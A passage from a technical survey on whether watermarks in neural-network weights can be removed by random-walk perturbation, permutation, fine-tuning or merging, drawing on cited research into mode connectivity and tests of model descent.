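The attacker chooses the threshold q before seeing the marked weights, which avoids the problem of a threshold that depends on the key. If the marked model scores at least q, the attacker runs the same walk as before, starting from its weights. After the mixing time, the distribution of the weights is within ε_dist of the stationary distribution π. The architecture, the benchmark, P and q determine π, and the key has no influence on it. The probability that the detector flags the final weights is therefore at most

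Σ_w π(w) × Pr_k[Detect(k, w) = 1] + ε_dist ≤ ε_pos + ε_dist

Each term of the sum concerns one fixed setting of the weights, so the false positive rate must be low for every setting, not only for networks that people have trained. The detector may run the network on secret inputs or compare its weights with the original ones, as long as the owner fixed the original weights before drawing the key.

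Designers of weight marks adopt this condition. Christ and colleagues call a watermark sound if, for any fixed weights, the detector flags them for only a negligible share of keys. Some ownership tests, such as measuring how closely a suspect's weights resemble the owner's, have no random key. The theorem doesn't cover these directly, but a walk that mixed would defeat them too, because the final weights would be almost independent of the starting weights and would resemble the owner's no more than any other weights drawn from π.

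The second assumption is plausible for small changes. In *GaussMark*, Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025) plant a watermark by adding random noise to one layer of a language model, and find essentially no loss of quality. If the owner can add random noise without harming the model, an attacker can probably add a similar amount. As with text, though, small harmless changes don't necessarily connect all the good settings of the weights.

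### A key of one million random signs

Suppose an owner picks a million weights and tosses a coin for each, adding a small amount s for heads and subtracting s for tails. The key k is the list of signs, each +1 or −1. If w* denotes the original weights, the owner can test a suspect model with weights w by computing

z = Σ kᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*) / √(Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²)

For any fixed w other than the original, random signs give z a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, z exceeds 6 for at most one key in 66 million. A detector with a threshold of 6 therefore meets the first assumption. The bound holds for every w because z is divided by the length of the difference. GaussMark's detector divides in a similar way, but it examines text instead of weights, so GaussMark is an output mark even though its signal enters through the weights.

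Because the false positive rate is so low, an attacker could even use the marked model's own score as the threshold. A benchmark with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so by the earlier argument about coarse grades, the detector would flag the final weights with a probability of at most about 0.0015% plus the mixing error.

In the marked model, every term of the numerator equals s, so z = 1,000,000s / 1,000s = 1,000. Suppose an attacker adds independent noise once to every weight, with a standard deviation of 100s. The noise raises the numerator about as often as it lowers it, so the numerator's average stays at 1,000,000s. The denominator grows to about 100,000s, which makes the score about 10, give or take 1, and the detector still flags the model. To bring the average score down to 4, the noise's standard deviation would have to be 250 times the size of the mark.

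Next, suppose the model stays good as long as every weight is within 173s of its original value. The attacker nudges one weight at a time by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10s, and the quality check rejects any nudge that takes a weight out of range. After a long walk, each weight is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, so its typical distance from the original value is 100s, the same as after the single dose of noise.

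The table gives approximate scores for this walk and for one without the quality check. Without the check, 100 nudges are equivalent to the single dose.

| Nudges per weight | Score without the check | Weights out of range without the check | Score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 10 | 32 | 0% | 32 |
| 100 | 10 | 8% | 9.5 |
| 300 | 5.8 | 32% | 3.7 |
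| 500 | 4.5 | 44% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 58% | 0.2 |

Noise alone blurs the mark but leaves each weight's distribution centred on its marked value, so averaging over a million weights still reveals the signs of the owner's shifts. The quality check moves that centre. A weight that the owner shifted upward is slightly closer to the upper end of its range, so the check rejects slightly more upward nudges than downward ones. Over hundreds of nudges, this pulls the weight's average back to the middle of the range, which does not depend on the key.

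The result depends on where the range is centred. If it were centred on the marked weights instead, the walk would settle around the mark and the score would stay near 10 however long the walk lasted. Within a single good region, a benchmark fixed in advance can't move the range's centre to match the key. But if there are many separate good regions, the key can determine which one the marked model is in, just as a key can determine which island of good stories a marked story is on. An owner might create such regions by planting the mark early in training and letting the other weights adapt to it.

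The kind of nudge matters too. If every nudge were exactly 10s up or down, a weight that started at +s could reach +11s, +21s or −9s, but never −s, so the graph would not be irreducible and the score would again stay near 10. Nudges of varying size avoid this problem.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, report a similar contrast for a mark on the output of two real models. Single changes, such as rounding the weights, left detection rates at 86% to 95%, while 500 steps of further training cut them to 29% and 12%.

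### Holding the whole model

An attacker trying to remove the watermark from a text has that one text and can query the model that wrote it. A thief with a model's weights can read every parameter, run the model on any number of inputs, and calculate how each weight affects the answers, which can make the mark easy to find. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which presents a platform for watermarking open models, gives the example of a watermark added to the biases of the output layer, constants that raise or lower each token's score. Many open models have no such biases, so a thief who finds them can delete them.

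Sometimes a thief can't find the mark even with full access to the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, which let someone with a secret key change a model's answer by slightly altering the input. For one particular learning method, the researchers plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with the full network and its training data, assuming a certain lattice problem is hard. An attacker using the random walk doesn't need to find the mark, but the walk does have to change the parameters that hold it.

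Weights also have a symmetry that texts lack. In a layer with 1,000 hidden units, the attacker can reorder the units, along with their connections, in about 4 × 10^2,567 ways without changing the network's answers. Reordering alone can bring the million-sign score down to chance, because it moves the weights to new positions. The owner can counter this by matching each unit with its original before running the test.

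In the theorem, each ordering of the network's hidden neurons counts as a separate setting of the weights. Small changes to the weights may never lead from one ordering to another without ruining the network along the way. If so, the high-quality graph splits into a huge number of disconnected parts. But the attacker can connect these particular parts by adding random reorderings to P, since reordering never lowers the score.

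As with text, P must not depend on the key. A thief who runs short of training data might generate more with the stolen model. If the model also marks its output, training on that output could reinforce the mark, since Christ and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on watermarked text learned to produce the watermark themselves.

### Quality on a sample of inputs

Unlike an essay, which a judge can read in full, a network can't be tested on every possible input, so the attacker has to estimate its quality from a sample. On 1,000 random questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score between 78.7% and 81.3%, so one test can't reliably detect a loss of one percentage point. Using the same questions at every step keeps the quality function fixed, as the theorem requires, but the walk can then drift towards networks that do well on those questions and worse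 on others.

This drift gets worse as the number of weights grows. Suppose the good settings of a million weights form a ball, and quality falls steadily from its centre to its edge. About 99.995% of the ball's volume is in the outermost 0.001% of its radius, so a walk that mixes will almost certainly end at the lowest score the attacker allows. As with program tests, the walk can also damage any ability that the benchmark doesn't cover.

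A sample also provides almost no information about rare inputs. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, a test with 1,000 random inputs will miss the fault 99.9% of the time. Some owners use a model's answers to rare inputs as the watermark. For example, an owner could train an image classifier with ten categories to give randomly chosen answers to 100 strange pictures. The key is the list of answers, and the detector flags any model that matches at least 30 of them. A network made without the key matches about ten on average, and it matches 30 or more for only about one key in 40 million.

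The attacker's benchmark won't contain those 100 pictures, so the attacker can't use it to check whether the planted answers are still there. But for the same reason, removing those answers won't lower the model's score. If the walk mixes, the model will give the planted answers only as often as chance predicts. The attack could fail if the walk hardly changes the answers to these pictures, however much it changes the rest of the network.

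This is a particular problem if P is a short training run. Ordinary training changes a weight only if the change affects the model's performance on the training data. If some weights matter only for the strange pictures, training on normal pictures won't change them, and the planted answers may survive indefinitely.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can persist in this way. In one of their constructions, the network checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, and changes its output if it is. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure that only queries the original and altered networks can find an input on which they differ. The backdoor also survives further training by gradient descent, the standard training method.

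If an owner used such a backdoor as a watermark, a walk made only of gradient steps would never reach an unmarked network, so the graph would not be irreducible. Adding random noise to the weights might still break the signature check, since the proof of persistence covers only gradient-based changes. A thief who inspects the weights might also recognise the signature check and remove it, because this construction hides the backdoor only from people who query the network.

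### The price of an independent model

A walk that mixed would remove much more than the watermark, because it would turn the stolen network into a nearly independent one that passes the same benchmark. Anyone with the resources to train an equally good network from scratch can get the same result without a walk, just as an attacker with a good unmarked model can use it to write a new essay. The theorem is therefore useful to a thief only if the walk takes fewer resources than training.

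In the million-sign example, 1,000 nudges per weight require a billion quality checks, which would take about 32 years at one check per second. An attacker can save time by nudging many weights at once, but only if enough of the combined changes pass the check.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) measured how much computation a serious attempt at mixing takes for small networks. Their goal was to sample networks in proportion to how plausible each one was given the training data, not to remove watermarks. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make long moves and so avoids the slow wandering of a simple random walk.

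For a small image classifier, each new sample took 70,248 passes through the training data. If ordinary training takes 300 passes, one sample takes as much computation as training about 230 networks. The whole experiment, with three separate walks, took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes of ordinary training.

Even then, the walks had not fully mixed. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between walks with the variation within each walk, a standard test of whether walks from different starting points have reached the same distribution. By this measure, 91% of the image classifier's predicted probabilities looked well mixed, as did 98% of those from a film-review classifier. Most weights looked well mixed too, but some clearly did not.

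A later analysis, *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022), found signs of poor mixing in the predictions as well. On some kinds of corrupted images, accuracy differed between walks by up to eight percentage points, much more than it varied within a single walk.

These results suggest that predictions stop depending on the starting point sooner than weights do. A thief may therefore find it harder to erase a mark detected in individual weights than one detected in the network's ordinary answers. But the walks began at separate random starting points, and erasing the influence of a starting point is much harder than erasing a small mark. As with text, a mark can become undetectable long before the walk mixes, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

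A thief with too little computing power for either training or mixing may be unable to remove a mark. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proves that watermarks which resist such a thief exist for some classification tasks. The owner has enough computing power to learn an accurate classifier, but the attacker doesn't. The proof doesn't conflict with the restated theorem, which allows the attacker as many steps as the walk needs.

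### How a weight mark can be provably unremovable

Christ and colleagues also prove a watermark unremovable, but they assume limits on the attacker's knowledge instead of computing power. Their scheme adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε to the n biases of a language model's output layer, one for each token in the vocabulary. The noise is the key, and the detector checks how strongly a suspect model's biases correlate with it, much as in the million-sign example.

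They assume that, after seeing the marked model M′, the attacker's belief about the original model is "normally distributed in a particular representation space of models, and centered at M′". Theorem 1 gives the distribution of the original biases as N(0, ε²I), which is centred at zero, but the proof applies it to the difference between the original and marked biases. The assumption is therefore that, to the attacker, each original bias equals the marked bias plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, so the attacker has no idea in which direction the owner moved any of the biases.

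Quality in this theorem is the distance between the attacker's biases and the original ones. The attacker succeeds by evading the detector while keeping that distance within εn/√(log n). For a vocabulary of 50,000, this limit is more than 50 times the length of the mark, which is about ε√n. Christ and colleagues prove that the attacker still almost never succeeds when n is large. As with the single dose of noise, the reason is that an attacker who doesn't know the mark's direction has to move very far to cancel it by luck.

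Unlike this attacker, the random-walk attacker has a quality oracle. If this attacker could query the distance between any set of biases and the original, it could quickly remove the watermark. It would query the marked biases, then query again after raising each bias by 1 in turn. For a vocabulary of 50,000, it could calculate every original bias from the 50,001 answers. Even an oracle that only indicated whether the biases were close enough to the original would let the attacker take a random walk through a region centred on the original biases instead of the marked ones. Each answer gives the attacker information about the original, so the assumption no longer holds. The two theorems are compatible because they describe attackers with different information.

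The assumption can also fail without an oracle. It holds exactly only if the attacker knew nothing about the original biases before seeing the marked ones. An attacker who knows that the original model had no output biases, as in the example from *OpenMarkX*, can recover it by setting all the biases to zero. An attacker with plenty of good text could probably also retrain the biases towards their original values.

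The published proof that this detector has few false positives mistakenly treats the length of the mark as roughly εn, when it is only about ε√n. For some weights very far from the original, the detector gives a false positive for a fixed share of keys, however large n is. Such weights would make a useless model, so the error matters little in practice. Dividing the correlation by the length of the difference, as in the million-sign example, would fix the error, but the attacker's permitted distance would have to be slightly smaller.

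Christ and colleagues extend their result to a detector that sees only the model's text, but that proof lets the attacker change only the output biases. They also tested removing the mark from OPT-6.7B by adding noise to the biases once. When ε was at least 0.6, noise of the same size as the mark left more than 80% of responses detectable. Noise five times as large reduced the quality score to nearly 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. These attacks had no quality check to return the biases towards a region independent of the key, so they test a single disturbance, not a mixing walk.

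## Can a model's weights be changed until they no longer show their origin?

For the theorem to apply to weights, changes to them must often preserve the network's quality, sequences of such changes must connect the good networks, and the random walk must be long enough that its endpoint no longer shows where it started. Researchers have gathered evidence on all three conditions, mostly to understand training or to detect copied models.

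### Changes that leave the answers alone

Some changes to the weights are certain to preserve quality because they don't affect what the network computes. For example, a network might have one input, x, and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network then multiplies each neuron's output by that neuron's outgoing weight and adds the two products.

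| Network | Neuron 1 (in, out) | Neuron 2 (in, out) | Output for x = 5 | Output for x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 | −1, 4 | 30 | 20 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 4 | 2, 3 | 30 | 20 |
| Neuron 1 rescaled | 4, 1.5 | −1, 4 | 30 | 20 |

Swapping the neurons only changes the order in which the network adds two numbers. Rescaling doesn't change the result either, because doubling a neuron's incoming weight doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weight cancels this out. The three networks give the same output for every x, so they score the same on any benchmark.

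Suppose the owner has hidden one bit of a watermark in whether the first neuron's incoming weight is larger than the second's. The swap flips that bit. If the bit instead depended on whether the first incoming weight exceeds 3, it would survive the swap but not the rescaling. A detector that uses only the network's outputs must return the same result for all three networks. So must a detector that uses only the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, ignoring order, because the products are always 6 and −4. Quantities that the changes leave the same, like these products, are called invariants.

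Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, allow further changes of this kind. Their attention layers, which determine how much each token influences the others, compare tokens using the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying one matrix by a suitable third matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. Computers round their results, so the model's outputs can still change slightly. In *SELF* (2025), which proposes a test for copied models, reordering the weights throughout a language model changed its logits by about 0.00008.

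If quality depends only on the network's answers, a perturbation oracle made of these changes has ε_pert = 1, apart from rounding. But the walk cannot reach a network that answers differently, so the high-quality graph is not irreducible. The walk can still mix among networks that compute the same function. One random shuffle of the neurons makes their order independent of the original order, which erases a mark stored in the order but not one in the network's behaviour.

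### How designers of weight marks responded

Reordering a network's neurons was already a known threat to watermarks when *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) proposed a defence. The owner feeds the suspect network specially made inputs that identify each neuron, restores the original order, and then reads the watermark.

A few months later, *Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (2022) reported that chains of function-preserving changes had reduced the hidden messages of nine leading schemes to almost random bits. All nine schemes read their mark from a network's internals. The attack needed no training data and, like Zhang and colleagues' universal attacker, no knowledge of the scheme. Unlike theirs, it needed no quality oracle, because it provably preserved the network's performance. It is also much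 less general, since it can't alter a mark in the network's outputs.

Later watermarking schemes handle the same changes in two opposite ways. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) uses them to make the mark. Each recipient gets a copy that works identically but has its own arrangement of weights, which lets the owner identify who leaked a copy. The scheme combines several kinds of change, so the mark survives if a recipient redoes only one of them. In principle, a recipient who redoes them all can still remove it. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) instead builds its mark on invariants, to withstand reordering, rescaling and the matrix changes in attention layers.

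Tests for copied models, which don't require a planted mark, developed in the same way. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares four well-known language models with fine-tuned versions, which were trained further for a particular use. Shuffling the hidden units of the fine-tuned versions lowered a direct measure of weight similarity by between 0.93 and 0.99, on a scale where identical weights score 1. A score built on invariants changed by less than one ten-millionth. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tried four kinds of reordering on two models and also found that direct comparison of weights degraded, while methods based on invariants or on the network's internal activity still worked.

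But a thief can also copy a model's weights into a different architecture, a case that *FNF* (2026) considers. Most tests don't apply there, because they assume that both models have the same architecture.

### Random changes that keep the score

To reach a network that answers differently, the walk needs only some of its attempted changes to preserve quality. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a little random noise to the weights of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often the score on a task rose by at least a given margin. With a margin of zero, this frequency is the theorem's ε_pert, measured at a single point of the graph. For the margins they examined, the frequency rose steadily with model size.

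This is encouraging for an attacker, but the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Gan and Isola found this when they tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. An attacker who wants to keep all of the model's abilities has to check each one, and so will accept fewer changes. If a change had an independent 50% chance of passing each of seven tasks, about one change in 128 would pass them all.

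*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) disputes the explanation for these gains. It obtained the same improvements by adding fixed random numbers to the model's logits, with all the weights unchanged. Much of the benefit may therefore come from shifting the output rather than from better networks nearby, though the paper does not rule out useful structure around the original weights. The dispute matters little for ε_pert, because the theorem applies regardless of why a score holds up. It matters more for forgetting, since a walk that only shifted the output would not change marks in the inner layers.

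Both studies also started from a finished model, whereas the theorem requires a minimum success rate at every point the walk might visit. A model's tolerance for noise may also depend on how it was trained. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves, for a simplified two-layer network, that the same amount of random noise does more damage as pretraining continues beyond a certain point.

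### Low-loss paths between networks

A random walk through a model's weights can remove all trace of its starting point only if it can reach good networks unrelated to the original, such as those that somebody else trained from scratch. In 2018, two groups found paths between trained networks along which the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stayed low. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, joined networks by curves. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, started with a straight line between two networks and bent it until it avoided regions of high loss. These results challenged the long-held picture of each well-trained network at the bottom of its own valley, with ridges of high loss in between.

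The evidence that low-loss paths connect independently trained networks was weaker than it first appeared. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bug in Garipov and colleagues' training script limited their method to networks that were already close together. Two of the larger networks they joined had also started from the same pretrained model. When Tian and colleagues ran Draxler and colleagues' program four times, the highest training loss along the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. An untrained network of this kind has a loss of about 2.3 and a well-trained one about 0.01, so these paths did pass through regions of high loss.

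Tian and colleagues then found much better paths between separately trained image classifiers. Their method moves one network a small step towards the other, usually one layer at a time, and trains it briefly after each step to bring the loss back down. In at least ten runs for each of three network designs, the training loss stayed below 0.1 along the whole path. With extra tuning, they kept it below 0.006 for one design.

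Low training loss does not guarantee quality on new data. For one network design, the loss on test images rose along the path while the training loss stayed low. An attacker who scored networks on new images might reject those in the middle of the path.

Based on these paths, Tian and colleagues suggest that all networks trained in the usual way may lie in one connected region, but they know of no theory that establishes this. *Model Merging* (2026), which covers ways of combining networks, likewise describes the existing theory of connectedness as falling short of a general theorem. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) makes the same conjecture for small networks that add numbers modulo 97. In ten runs of Tian and colleagues' method on such networks, accuracy along the paths stayed above 99.85%.

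In August 2026, *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* described the question as largely unexplored outside classifiers and reported the first such paths between generative models. There seems to be no comparable evidence yet for large language models that different companies trained from scratch.

### Why a random walk may miss the path

Tian and colleagues' method moves the weights towards a second trained network at every step and uses training data to repair the damage this causes. The random-walk attacker has no second network to aim for, and if they had one, they could use it instead of the stolen one.

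Two regions of good weights can be connected by a path that is easy to follow with a map but almost impossible to find by chance. Suppose the regions are rooms with a doorway in the wall between them, and the wall extends in 100 directions instead of the usual two. If the doorway is half as wide as the wall in each direction, it takes up 1/2^100 of the wall, or less than one part in 10^30. A walk that hit the wall at a random place a billion times per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through. The graph is irreducible, so the theorem applies, but the walk mixes too slowly to be useful to a thief. Real networks have billions of weights, though their good regions may be joined by much wider openings.

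An experiment with a small network shows a milder version of this effect. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how long the random noise in training took to push the network out of a poor solution. The loss had to rise by only about 0.003 along the easiest way out, but the escape times implied a far higher effective barrier, because noise pushes the network in all directions and seldom along the easiest route.

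However, Izmailov and colleagues found that their long sampling runs mixed well in their predictions. They take this to suggest that single connected regions contain networks that behave quite differently. If so, a walk might change a model's answers a great deal without passing through a bottleneck. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) finds that how well the good regions connect depends on the data, the number of spare parameters in the network, and the sampler's prior assumptions about which weights are plausible.

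### Tests of descent

If a walk had mixed, nobody could tell from the final weights which model it started from. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed tests that can show, with a known error rate, whether two models began from separate random initial weights. Two models trained on the same data still count as independent if their initial weights were chosen independently.

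Their exact test uses the same symmetry that lets a thief disguise a model. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary before training, and ordinary training works the same way for every order. So if two models are unrelated, shuffling the units of one should make it neither more nor less similar to the other. The examiner shuffles one model's units 99 times, and if the unshuffled pair is more similar than all 99 shuffled pairs, the p-value is 1%.

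A faster version finds each unit's best match in the second model and checks whether matched units tend to have the same position. With ten units and unrelated models, the chance that every unit has the same position as its match is one in 3.6 million. Language models have thousands of units in each of many layers, so the p-values for related models can be too small for a computer to represent.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The models shared an ancestor in 69 of these pairs, and the tests identified all 69. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 by way of Code Llama, a programming model. The training after Llama 2 used 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The faster test still gave a p-value below 10^−307.

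Comparing the models' outputs was far less reliable than comparing their weights. Code Llama was trained from Llama 2, yet by a standard measure of how much two models' predictions differ, it was further from Llama 2 than the original LLaMA and Amber were, which had each started from their own random weights. Training had changed Code Llama's predictions enough to hide its origin from this measure, though the origin could still be identified from its weights.

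Zhu and colleagues point out that a thief can defeat the exact test by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. Their more robust test uses the two sets of weights from which many language models compute each hidden unit. Any reordering has to move both sets together, so the examiner matches the two models' units once by each set and checks whether the matchings agree. They could not prove an error rate for this test, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. They also trained two models on the same data with the same method but different initial weights, and the test gave no value below 0.027 at any of the four points they checked during training.

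To imitate a determined thief, researchers replaced the 32 feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model one at a time, each with a new, wider layer trained to do the same job. The robust test linked every replacement to the original layer, with values of about 10^−26 or less. But the other 31 layers were unchanged each time, so the experiment doesn't establish what would happen if a thief replaced all 32.

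The tests can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, since two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor look just as related as the ancestor and its descendant. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to recover the family tree from patterns in the weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) uses a simpler signal, the spread of the attention weights in each layer. Reordering can't change that spread, but some other changes that preserve the model's function can.

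### What a traceable model says about the walk

The exact test suits the restated theorem well because the test's proof makes no assumption about how the second model was produced, so that model can be the endpoint of a random walk. If the walk has mixed, its endpoint is nearly independent of the original, and the test gives a p-value of 1% or less with probability at most 1% plus ε_dist. A p-value of 10^−307 therefore rules out mixing for all practical purposes.

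The lineage test for text supports the same kind of conclusion, but it required a language model to choose between two given originals. The test for weights needs only one candidate and has a proven false alarm rate. As with text, a negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. The exact test classifies a copy with reordered weights as unrelated, even though the copy gives the same answers as the original, including any watermark in them.

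Fine-tuned models remain traceable, as one would expect. Fine-tuning follows the gradient from the original weights to nearby weights that suit the new task, and nothing in it pushes the weights to lose the rest of what they encode. The random-walk attack would keep making changes long after the score had stopped improving. Nobody seems to have run such a walk on a language model's weights and then tested whether the result could be traced to the original, so we can infer little from the 750 billion tokens about how long one would take.

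A model can lose its watermark and still be traceable. The descent tests can use tiny similarities across billions of weights, whereas a watermark may depend on one layer or on a slight preference for certain words. Ordinary fine-tuning often badly weakens such watermarks, but descent remains detectable after far more training.

### Compression, merging and fine-tuning

The most systematic measurements are of output watermarks that an open model's owner trains or writes into its weights so that users can't simply switch them off.

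In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) put several of these marks into Llama-2-7B, changed the model in common ways, and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens after each change. The table gives the share of passages that the detector flagged at a false positive rate of 5%. They added the green-list mark by training the model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself. GaussMark and the mark by Christ and colleagues both add random noise to weights, and the mark by Christ and colleagues adds it to the output biases.

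| Change to the model | Green list | GaussMark | Christ and colleagues' mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Removing half of the weights (Wanda) | 100% | 97% | – |
| Merging half and half with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% | 23% |
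| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% | 51% |

Compression hardly affected the marks. Gloaguen and colleagues note that compression methods are designed to keep the model as close as possible to the original, and so preserve the mark. Fine-tuning on web text did the most damage. Detection of a fourth mark, which uses a sequence of random numbers like the EXP scheme, fell from 81% to 9% after 500 steps, not far above the 5% that the detector would flag with no mark left. Shekhar and colleagues also found that rounding did far less damage than further training.

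With 100 passages per test, these percentages could easily be off by several points. They would also be lower at a false positive rate strict enough for accusing students.

The fine-tuning text also affected how much of the mark survived. Gloaguen and colleagues tested every model on general, news-like passages, where those fine-tuned on mathematics kept more of their mark. When they tested on mathematical text instead, detection dropped significantly. Fine-tuning seems to remove a mark fastest from the kind of text it uses. A thief who adapts a model for one purpose may therefore erase the mark from that kind of text but leave it elsewhere. The owner could still detect it by querying the model on other subjects, if they have access.

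Marks last longer if the model learns them from more text. Gloaguen and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small older model, to produce the green-list mark using either 40 million or about 9 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each version on mathematics for 2,500 steps. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged 48% of passages from the version trained on 40 million tokens. With 9 billion tokens, it flagged 81% when the mark was added to an existing model and 91% when the model learned it from the start of training. The gain was much smaller after fine-tuning on web text, where the corresponding rates were 47%, 63% and 57%.

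Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training. Merging a marked model with its unmarked original is a strange attack, because anyone who has the original doesn't need to remove the mark. Gloaguen and colleagues use this as a hard test. In practice, people mostly merge models that all descend from the released, marked version.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tested how everyday merging and fine-tuning affect watermarks in Llama-3.1-8B. At a false positive rate of 1%, fine-tuning alone cut detection of the green-list mark from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject used for fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. Detection of GaussMark fell from about 89% to 34% when they merged the marked model half and half with the unmarked original.

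Scharff and colleagues then trained the mark to survive merging. At each training step, they temporarily mixed the model with its unmarked original and adjusted the model so that the mixture would still produce the watermark. For one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Before merging, text quality was about the same as the standard version's. When they merged two fine-tuned descendants, detection was higher than for either one, so the merge recovered part of the mark that fine-tuning had weakened.

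This is a defence for a weak watermark, because the owner has to anticipate a change to train against it. It worked against two merging methods that the training had not included, but Scharff and colleagues did not test it against an attacker trying to remove the mark.
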